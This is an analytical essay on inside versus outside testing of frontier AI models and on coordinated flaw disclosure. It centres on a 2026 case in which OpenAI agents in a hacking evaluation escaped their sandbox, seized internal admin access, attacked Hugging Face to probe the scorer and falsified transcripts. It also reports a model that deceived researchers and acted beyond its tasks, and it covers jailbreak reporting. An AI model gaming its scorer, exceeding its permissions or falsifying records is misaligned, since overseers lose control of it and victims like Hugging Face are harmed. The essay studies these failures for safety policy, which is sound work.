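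Almost all of this evidence comes from the companies. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools, then refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. NIST does the same on CAISI's behalf. Neither statement lists the flaws or rates how serious they were, so outsiders can't check whether the companies chose flattering examples.

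In a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, METR found misbehaviour that was new to Anthropic but minor, so the test meets two of the three conditions. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol that year and found that it could increasingly sustain long, complicated hacking operations. OpenAI (2026) cited that result in its first statement on the Hugging Face attack, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took part. UK AISI had measured the model's ability but had not tested OpenAI's sandbox.

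### What METR added to OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack

Outsiders noticed the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, though only because they were its victims. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its agents until 20 July, a day after an internal alert about something else the agents had done.

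OpenAI's staff had seen warnings for two months. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, in May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to the hacking evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack began.

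Insiders had therefore found at least a good part of the problem. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't recognised the significance of the message board. A red team that only looked for flaws might have given OpenAI another warning like the ones it already had. An outsider with the standing to insist that the tests stop would have helped more.

OpenAI then invited METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, to examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI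 researchers.

METR's most useful conclusion was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They believed it would check their methods and fail them for cheating, though OpenAI had not switched on any such check. OpenAI had written on 21 July that the models attacked to "obtain test solutions directly" from Hugging Face's database, but METR concluded that they could already produce the answer to any task within hours of setting up the board.

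The difference matters for preventing a repeat. A company that thinks its agents are stealing answers will guard the answers better. METR's account points instead to the tests themselves, because the benchmark's developers estimated that 30–40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, which left many agents with no honest way to succeed. OpenAI's own report also linked the worst behaviour to potentially impossible tasks, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

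METR also found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The public had previously thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part, which makes it hard to blame the incident on a few unusual runs.

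Agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. The falsifications METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer, not people. Still, a company that investigates incidents by reading such records needs to know that its agents can alter them. METR also described the agents' instructions, under which only the intended method would count. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report left out the prompt.

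All this added a lot to public knowledge, but it is less clear how much of it OpenAI had missed. OpenAI was still investigating, its staff supplied the data, and METR's work partly informed OpenAI's report. OpenAI had also described the message board in a conference talk on 5 August, while METR's work was under way. The motive is the strongest candidate for an insider mistake that outsiders corrected, because OpenAI had already published a different explanation. Even so, METR was explaining a known incident, not looking for an unknown flaw.

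OpenAI's terms left large gaps in METR's investigation. The two agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover. The questions and dates excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and repairs, the earlier misbehaviour in training, and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR couldn't run the internal model responsible for about 95% of the activity. To get through the transcripts in time, METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and warned that it might not have noticed if the model had misled it. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from exceptions it marked.

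The investigation therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch the next incident. In its October review, METR judged that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Problems that insiders caught

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

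This is strong evidence for inside testing. The problem was serious, and OpenAI gave up a model it expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Outsiders who could test only released products, as under the terms OpenAI and Anthropic discussed earlier in the year, could not have found the problem in time.

OpenAI itself had caught another problem before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It determined that the model's hacking ability could reach the company's "critical" threshold and slowed the launch to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

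Outsiders may deserve some of the credit for these catches. OpenAI made both decisions after the Hugging Face attack, when everyone knew what to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as revised on 9 September, discusses how one of its alignment tests relates to that incident. A company's testers can learn from an outside discovery and then catch the same kind of problem themselves, and a simple count of who caught what would leave out the outsiders' contribution.

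Insiders probably catch far more flaws than anyone reports. Engineers fix most flaws during development, and companies have little reason to announce a bug that never reached a customer. GPT-6.1 Astra became news because OpenAI cancelled a launch.

Some outside tests have mostly confirmed what the company hoped. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR examined whether the model was deliberately hiding its abilities and judged this unlikely. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR reach that conclusion and also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the test results weren't misleading. This reassurance is useful to customers and governments, who have less reason to believe the company, but it isn't evidence that outside teams find more than inside teams do.

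Whether testers find failures also depends on how hard they look. The GPT-6 Astra system card warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The same applies when a rival tests a chatbot for a week and reports nothing new.

### Why the published cases are a poor sample

Companies choose most of their outside testers, which can make outside testing look either less or more effective than it usually is. A company that wants reassurance can hire a lenient tester or set narrow questions, while one that wants to improve can choose highly skilled testers and give them extensive access, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with UK AISI. The government tests probably show what outsiders can find under unusually good conditions, which is more than a typical outside test would find.

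Outside testers also depend on companies to invite them back, which can influence what they report. METR, which used about $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI in its August investigation, disclosed that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though METR stood by its conclusions. It was good of METR to disclose this, but readers can't tell what those decisions changed. Other testers have the same incentive to protect their access and may not disclose it.

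Publication adds another bias. A company will readily describe a flaw that an outsider found and its engineers fixed in a day. It has good security reasons, as well as a commercial one, to keep quiet about a flaw it can't fix. The public record therefore makes repairs look quicker and more complete than they probably are.

Outsiders usually get less time than insiders, which makes them look worse. METR originally had two days at OpenAI and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. OpenAI later invited it back twice and supplied around a thousand more. Each return visit substantially deepened METR's understanding and led it to revise its report. A report written after the first two days would have been thinner and wrong in places. Until the third visit, METR thought that a term the agents used constantly referred to a phase of a project, when it was an agent's name.

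The order of testing also affects how many flaws each team finds. The first team finds the easy ones, so a later team will find fewer even if it is better, though what it finds is more likely to be new. If a company finds and fixes 30 flaws and an outside team then finds three more, those totals don't show which team is more skilled.

How much outsiders can add also depends on what insiders look for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and hacking. Staff may do more than their company's framework promises, and some companies may have revised their frameworks since. But if the frameworks are a fair guide to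 what insiders test, an outside team that tests the same categories will mostly repeat their work. It would add more by spending some of its time on risks it thinks the company has overlooked.

### Estimating how many flaws both teams missed

Comparing an inside team's list of flaws with an outside team's could give an estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many bugs their reviewers missed.

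Suppose insiders find 40 flaws, outsiders find 25, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The insiders found 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all the flaws that exist, the total is 100, because 40 is 40% of 100. In general,

estimated total = insiders' flaws × outsiders' flaws / shared flaws

which here gives 40 × 25 / 10 = 100. Together the teams found 55 different flaws (40 + 25 − 10), so about 45 remain unfound.

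The estimate depends heavily on how many flaws the lists share:

| Shared flaws | Estimated total | Different flaws found | Estimated still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 10 | 100 | 55 | 45 |
| 20 | 50 | 45 | 5 |

The method assumes that a flaw's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. This could easily be false for teams from two AI companies, since they may have read the same papers and may use the same automated tools. The more an outside team resembles the company's own staff, the more their lists will tend to overlap, and the fewer remaining flaws the formula will estimate. Suppose there are 100 flaws in total, but similar methods raise the overlap from 10 to 20. The formula then gives a total of 50 and suggests that only 5 flaws are left to find, when there are actually 55.

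Even teams that use different methods can produce this error, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones. Two teams work separately, and each finds 90% of the easy flaws and 10% of the hard ones, or 26 in total. On average, both teams find about 17 of the same flaws, nearly all of them easy, so together they find about 35 different flaws. The formula estimates a total of about 40, so the company would think that about 5 remained, when the real number is about 65, nearly all of them hard.

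The estimate can also be too high. If the company shows outsiders its list of flaws and asks them to look elsewhere, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises, even though the system has no more flaws than before. Anthropic gave government testers its records of known vulnerabilities, which was a sensible way to find new flaws but would have distorted this estimate.

Chance also affects the estimate when the numbers are small. If there were really 100 flaws and the teams worked independently, the overlap would usually be between 6 and 14 flaws, which would give estimates of the total from about 170 down to about 70.

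A company could still get a useful estimate if both teams tested the same unchanged version and kept their lists apart until they had finished. Someone from neither team should then match the lists, using a rule agreed in advance for when two reports describe the same flaw. Without that rule, ten rewordings of one jailbreak could count as one flaw or ten, which would change the total. Serious flaws need their own estimate, because a hundred trivial ones could obscure them in a combined total. The most likely errors make the total too low, so the company should treat it as a minimum.

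The published cases don't include the numbers needed to tell whether outside teams find flaws that inside teams miss. For example, OpenAI disclosed that UK AISI made more than a dozen reports, but not how many of the reported flaws OpenAI already knew about.

### Checking the estimate with planted flaws

A company can check how thorough its testers are by hiding flaws and counting how many they find. Anthropic did this with a single hidden aim in its auditing game. In a safeguard test, a third party could secretly add 20 weaknesses to a sealed copy of the system, let the inside and outside teams attack it, and then destroy it. The test needs a copy because nobody should plant flaws in a product that customers are using.

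Planted flaws can show when capture–recapture underestimates how many flaws remain unfound. In the example with 20 shared flaws, the teams found 45 of an estimated 50 real flaws, or 90%. If they also found only 11 of 20 planted flaws, or 55%, and were equally good at finding real ones, the real total would be about 82 (45 / 0.55), with 37 still unfound instead of 5.

Twenty planted flaws give only a rough measurement. Finding 11 of them is consistent with a true success rate from about 32% to 77%, which would put the total of real flaws between roughly 60 and 140. Even the low end of that range is above 50, so the company would know not to trust its first estimate.

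The bigger difficulty is planting realistic flaws. Engineers can plant only flaws that engineers have already thought of, but a company worries most about the ones nobody there has imagined. Rivals could help by each supplying flaws it has found and fixed in its own safeguards, which the third party could recreate in the other company's test copy. This would show fairly directly whether one company's testers can find the problems another company has had, without requiring the supplying company to reveal any flaws it hadn't fixed.

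The same approach could test what happens after someone finds a flaw. OpenAI's responders saw signs of trouble on 27 June and 5 July, but the evaluations still went ahead. A simulated escape should therefore test whether staff notice it and whether they then stop the evaluation.

### The missing comparison

Neither capture–recapture nor planted flaws can show whether a team finds new flaws because it comes from outside the company. Almost any fresh team will find something the first team missed, because it brings more hours and a few new ideas. To tell whether being an outsider matters, a company would have to compare outsiders with additional staff of its own, and no company appears to have published such a comparison.

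To compare inside and outside teams, a company could finish its normal testing, freeze the system, and give a third party a sealed list of every flaw it knows about. Two new teams would then test identical copies, one made up of company staff who haven't worked on the system's safeguards and the other from outside the company. Both would get the same number of people, hours and queries, and the same access to documents and to versions without safeguards. Judges who don't know which team wrote a report would decide whether each flaw is serious and whether it is on the sealed list. The teams would be compared by the number of new, serious flaws each one found.

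Matching the teams' skill would be the hardest part. If the outsiders are specialists from CAISI and the insiders are whichever employees are available, the test will mostly measure experience. The organisers could recruit people with similar records in earlier contests or set both groups the same qualifying task. The main argument for cross-company testing is that people who train frontier models themselves do better than other outsiders, and adding a third team from a rival developer would show whether this is true.

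One trial would prove very little. Suppose the outsiders found six new, serious flaws and the fresh insiders found three. If the teams were equally good, the outsiders would still find at least six of the nine about a quarter of the time. If the outsiders found 24 and the insiders 12, the chance of a lead at least that large would fall to about 3%. Finding that many flaws would probably take several companies and several models, so an industry body or a government institute would be better placed to run the trials than any one developer.

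The cost would be modest for companies of this size, and the answer would affect how they spend much larger sums. If outsiders clearly found more flaws, developers would have a strong reason to bring them in before every major release. If fresh insiders did just as well, moving employees between teams would be the cheapest way to find more. The case for outside testing would then depend on whether outsiders are more willing to report what they find.

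## Reporting the findings and getting them fixed

Testing improves safety only if someone fixes the flaws it finds. OpenAI's staff saw warnings before the Hugging Face attack, but the evaluations continued. Fixes are harder to arrange after a cross-company test because the people who found the flaw work for a different company from the people who can fix it.

The software industry reports and fixes flaws through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the affected companies in private, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can pass the report on to them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Gleave runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit that tested ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

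### Why AI flaws fit badly into software disclosure

A software flaw is usually a mistake in particular lines of code. Engineers correct the lines, the attack stops working, and customers learn from the published report that they should install the new version. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that AI flaws need their own procedure because machine learning models differ too much from ordinary software.

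The only way to find out whether a jailbreak affects another model is to try it. When a shared software component is faulty, companies can look up which products contain it. But jailbreaks work because models have learned similar behaviors, and there is no list of which models have learned them.

Repairs may also be partial. Retraining a model or adjusting a filter often only lowers an attack's success rate. If the rate falls from 40% to 2%, someone who can make 100 independent attempts still has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Blocking one attack can also leave many others working. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

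Publishing a jailbreak can spread it, since anyone who can read it can probably use it. It also does less good than publishing a software flaw, because the developer updates a chatbot on its own servers and customers have nothing to install. The developer of an open model, however, can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

### Recording and rating the flaw

Suppose one developer's testers find a jailbreak that gets another developer's chatbot to give useful answers to eight of ten forbidden questions about biological weapons.

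Testers should first record what they did, including the exact model version, how they accessed it, and how often the attack worked. If an attack succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, for example, the model's owner can later check whether a repair made any difference. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that most collect only the model's name or leave further details to an open-ended box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the product the person was using, and the person's location, because laws differ from place to place.

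The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Long forms give engineers more information but discourage people from reporting, so a short form suits members of the public. Contracted testers can reasonably fill in a long one.

The next step is to rate the flaw's severity, which determines how quickly the owner has to act. Anthropic has drafted a scale for jailbreaks that help with hacking, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. According to Quartz (2026), the scale considers how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could put it to use, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic's examples run from CJS-0, for help that any tutorial offers, to CJS-4, for a public prompt that switches off a model's caution across many kinds of attack.

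A rating on this scale can fall even if nobody fixes anything. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A model that found the flaw before it became public in 2021 would have helped attackers a great deal, but one that finds it now adds nothing because ordinary scanners can find it too. Lowering the rating over time is sensible, but it rewards an owner for stalling, so the deadline for a fix should depend on the rating on the day the testers reported the flaw.

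At present, the owner usually decides how serious a flaw is, even though it has a reason to rate the flaw too low. A rival's testers have a reason to rate it too high. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies grade jailbreaks against rubrics they often don't publish, and that a flaw one company puts in its top category might barely interest another. In a cross-company test, each side could rate the flaw separately and send serious disagreements to an independent specialist. The owner should use the higher rating until the specialist decides.

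### Telling the owner

Testers can report each flaw as they find it or save them all for the end of a round. Waiting keeps the system unchanged during the round. But the biology jailbreak works on a product the public is using, so the testers should report it the same day, to a named person, through an encrypted channel.

The contract should require the owner to acknowledge the report in writing, so that it can't pretend not to have seen it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from responding, because a record that a company knew of a risk could later help prove negligence.

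Like SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Meta lack a proper channel for reporting jailbreaks and exclude them from their vulnerability reporting programmes. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method of attack. They also dispute Google's reason, since some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

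### Deciding which other companies to warn

Testers who find a jailbreak in a rival's model will probably try it on their own company's model. If it works there too, they will be tempted to fix their own product before telling anyone. The contract should require them to tell the rival at once, and it should give both companies the same deadline for a fix.

A flaw found in one company's model may also exist in other companies' models. Telling only that company keeps the attack secret but leaves the others exposed, while telling every developer protects more people but makes a leak more likely. A coordinator could instead try the attack on the other models and warn only the companies it affects. This seems the best choice for severe flaws, provided the coordinator has permission to test those models.

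Confidentiality agreements often make it harder to report a flaw to every affected developer. Anthropic's bounty programme for biological and other weapons jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose flaws, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent, and OpenAI's has similar terms. Neither programme clearly allows participants to warn a second developer about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models. Anthropic's newer channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 is much better because it requires no confidentiality agreement and explicitly lets people report the same flaw to other companies.

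### A shared clearing centre

In 2025, 34 researchers proposed a shared system for these reports in *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarise it in a companion article, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The proposal has three main parts.

- A standard report form covers the system, the time, the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it breaks, and tags that help engineers set priorities. For bad outputs, the authors also want figures on how often they occur.
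- Testers get a checklist for researching in good faith and reporting responsibly. Companies publish rules of engagement and promise a safe harbour to anyone who follows them.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center passes each report to the developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies it affects, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, it sets the delay before publication and helps with requests for more time.

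*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* suggests that organisations could subscribe to tags on flaw reports. Meta might ask for every report about one of its Llama models, and a government agency for every report about cybersecurity. This is cheap to run and easy to automate, but a report carries a model's tag only if someone already knows or suspects that the flaw affects that model. The centre would therefore still need staff who can run the attack on other models.

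Longpre and several of the same researchers have since built part of the system, FLARE-AI, which they released on 1 July 2026. It has six required questions and up to 30 fields in all, and produces one report that the user can send to many organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that telling a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more. At launch FLARE-AI was still a demonstration, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

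Among other places, FLARE-AI can send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff will review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University. That is the closest thing yet to the proposed centre. FLARE-AI doesn't keep the reports, so thieves can't steal a stockpile of unfixed flaws from it, but someone else has to track whether the flaws are fixed.

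### What Frontier Model Forum members share

The largest developers already have a private channel. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

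They may share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into or tamper with a model, and signs that a model could help with weapons or hacking or act on its own. They may use what they learn only for safety and security, which includes planning red-team exercises, strengthening safeguards and generating training data to close known safety gaps. Two companies drafting a testing agreement could borrow this last permission.

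The biology jailbreak would clearly qualify. It is less certain that a member would share it, because the Frontier Model Forum publishes little about how members use the channel. Its February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their models' safety. It doesn't include the number of reports, which members sent them, or how quickly anyone acted. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share flaw reports with competitors, though confidential sharing would be hard for them to see.

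An online article, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share signs that Chinese developers were copying their models. All three lose money from such copying, so their sharing of these signs is weak evidence that they would share embarrassing flaws in their own safeguards.

The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reports to governments, because it argues that companies will share less if doing so triggers a legal duty to report. This is a good reason to keep minor faults and near misses confidential, but not to keep a severe flaw within the group after the owner has refused to fix it. The Forum could resolve much of the doubt by publishing yearly totals of reports and repairs, without naming companies. It plans to try sharing with developers that aren't members, which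 matters because SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are outside the agreement.

### The Paris Call's promise of shared alerts

Governments and companies made a broader promise on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The declaration stayed open for new signatures. The Dutch government's copy, dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

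In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories committed themselves to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" covering serious hacking incidents, failures to control AI, and earlier signs of serious harm. Alerts would go to other companies as well as to governments. However, these plans are tentative. The signatories recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", but they set no date for creating one and no time limit for sending an alert.

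The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks force. That criticism is fair, because the Paris Call would not currently oblige anybody to tell Mistral about the biology jailbreak.

### Setting a deadline, retesting and publishing

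The 90 days that researchers often give software companies to fix a flaw is too long for a severe jailbreak. Software companies get that long partly because their customers need time to install the repair, but an AI developer can change its filters for everyone at once. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A lasting repair may still take months if it requires retraining.

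The contract could therefore set two deadlines for severe flaws, perhaps a week for a temporary fix and 90 days for a lasting one. In the biology case, the owner might make its filter stricter straight away and accept that it will refuse more harmless questions for a while. If the owner needs longer, the coordinator should decide whether to extend the deadline. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires companies selling digital products to send an early warning of certain flaws and incidents within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report on a 14-day timetable, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). Those deadlines are for reporting, which is easier than repair.

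The original testers should check both the temporary fix and the lasting one, because a developer has an incentive to judge its own fix leniently. Someone should also keep the attack in a secure collection and run it on every new model, because new training can bring back an old flaw.

After the retest, the companies should publish a summary that discloses the flaw, its severity, when the owner learned of it and fixed it, and the retest results, but they can leave out the prompts. If the attack still works 2% of the time, the summary should give that figure instead of calling the flaw fixed. The Paris Call's signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which would be a natural place for these summaries. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want a clearing house to publish how many jailbreaks people find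 in each model and how long repairs take. Those figures would let customers compare companies without helping an attacker much.

### When the owner won't or can't fix a severe flaw

An owner that can't repair a flaw can still reduce the danger, for example by limiting biology questions to vetted users, switching off a feature, or withdrawing the model. If it won't do any of these, others will have to press it to act. The problem is harder when several companies' models share a flaw that nobody knows how to repair, because any company that withdraws its model alone will lose customers to competitors whose models are no safer.

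Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a response to a related problem in *Coordinated Pausing*. Their scheme deals with models that have dangerous abilities and has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any already released, and stops publishing related research.
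3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards, ideally under outside supervision.
5. Developers resume only when the model meets a safety standard, which may be stricter than the one it failed.

The scheme has four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who warns other developers | What makes them pause | Who decides when to resume |
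|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer, by publishing its results | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Agreement between developers | The developer whose model failed | A contract with penalties | The developers together |
| Shared auditor | The auditor | Contracts with the auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The law, with fines | The regulator |

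Alaga and Schuett consider voluntary pauses the easiest option to start and the least desirable. They favour a shared auditor as a realistic compromise and think the law should eventually require pauses.

The biggest gap is that Alaga and Schuett don't define how dangerous a model must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another model must be for its developer to join in. Billions of dollars would depend on these definitions, so companies would find it hard to agree on them during a crisis. Enforcement is also weak without a law, since a developer could break its contract and pay the penalty. An agreement to pause also carries antitrust risks, though Alaga and Schuett think separate contracts with an outside body might reduce them.

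Developers could also game the scheme by training a model to pass the evaluations or by releasing a different version from the one tested. A company that is behind might try to trigger a pause so it can catch up, and the leader might use one to hold back everyone else. The risk of such misuse is especially high when the testers work for a rival. A rival's finding should therefore trigger an immediate retest by a neutral body, and only that body's result should trigger a pause. Even a pause called in good faith could end with a sudden jump in ability if developers keep improving their methods during it.

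The full scheme would be excessive for the biology jailbreak. The danger comes from the released products, so restricting them would help far more than stopping the training of new models. Stopping training makes more sense if a model is dangerous inside the company, as OpenAI's agents were in July 2026. No group of developers appears to have carried out a coordinated pause.

### Publication, notice to government and refusal of certification

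Publication is the easiest sanction to use because it needs no new institution. Barton-Cooper used a mild form of it in August 2026, ten months after his report, when he publicly described xAI's silence without revealing the jailbreak. Publication works best on companies that depend on a reputation for safety. Publishing the attack method too would put more pressure on the company, but it would let criminals use the attack before the flaw was fixed.

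Notice to a government can have a much stronger effect. In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of Fable 5's release. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and fears of Chinese access had alarmed officials. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the trigger as an alleged, narrow hacking jailbreak. Nearly 150 security leaders asked the administration to reverse its decision. Their organiser, Alex Stamos, said the restrictions had set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research. The administration had lifted them by 1 July.

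Amazon also develops AI models, so this was much like a rival's finding reaching the government before anyone had agreed how serious it was. Anthropic concluded that the industry needed a consistent way to judge jailbreaks, which led to its severity scale. A notice to government should include an independent severity rating and the model owner's reply. Officials would then be less likely to shut down a model over a minor flaw or ignore a severe one.

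Refusing certification would be more measured, because the penalty ends when the owner repairs the flaw. But it only puts pressure on the owner if customers, insurers or governments insist on a certificate, and no body yet certifies frontier models in this way. SAFA plans to certify auditors, and the White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor. Until that changes, testers who find a severe flaw that the owner hasn't repaired should report it to the government first. They should publish the flaw's existence once the deadline has passed, and the method of exploiting it only after the repair, if at all.

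### Signs that a programme is only for show

A narrow scope is the easiest sign to spot. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an OpenAI bounty for biological jailbreaks that covered one model in one desktop app for about three months. The post also criticises OpenAI's wider safety bounty for requiring attacks to work at least half the time. An attack that works one time in three would not qualify, even though an attacker could try it again.

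That wider bounty had paid for only six flaws since July 2025, most likely, the post's author thinks, because OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust. Outsiders can't check this explanation because OpenAI doesn't publish what it rejected or why. A narrow test can still be useful if the company is open about what the test left out.

A lack of deadlines or retests is a worse sign. Without deadlines, a company can keep a flaw "under review" until it retires the model. If a company announces a repair but won't let the original testers try the attack again, the public has only the company's word that the repair works.

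Outsiders can't easily tell when a company publishes only its good results, because they don't know about the tests that went badly. Companies could fix this by announcing each test when it begins, with the testers' names, the scope and a date for the results. If that date passed without a report, outsiders would at least know to ask for it.
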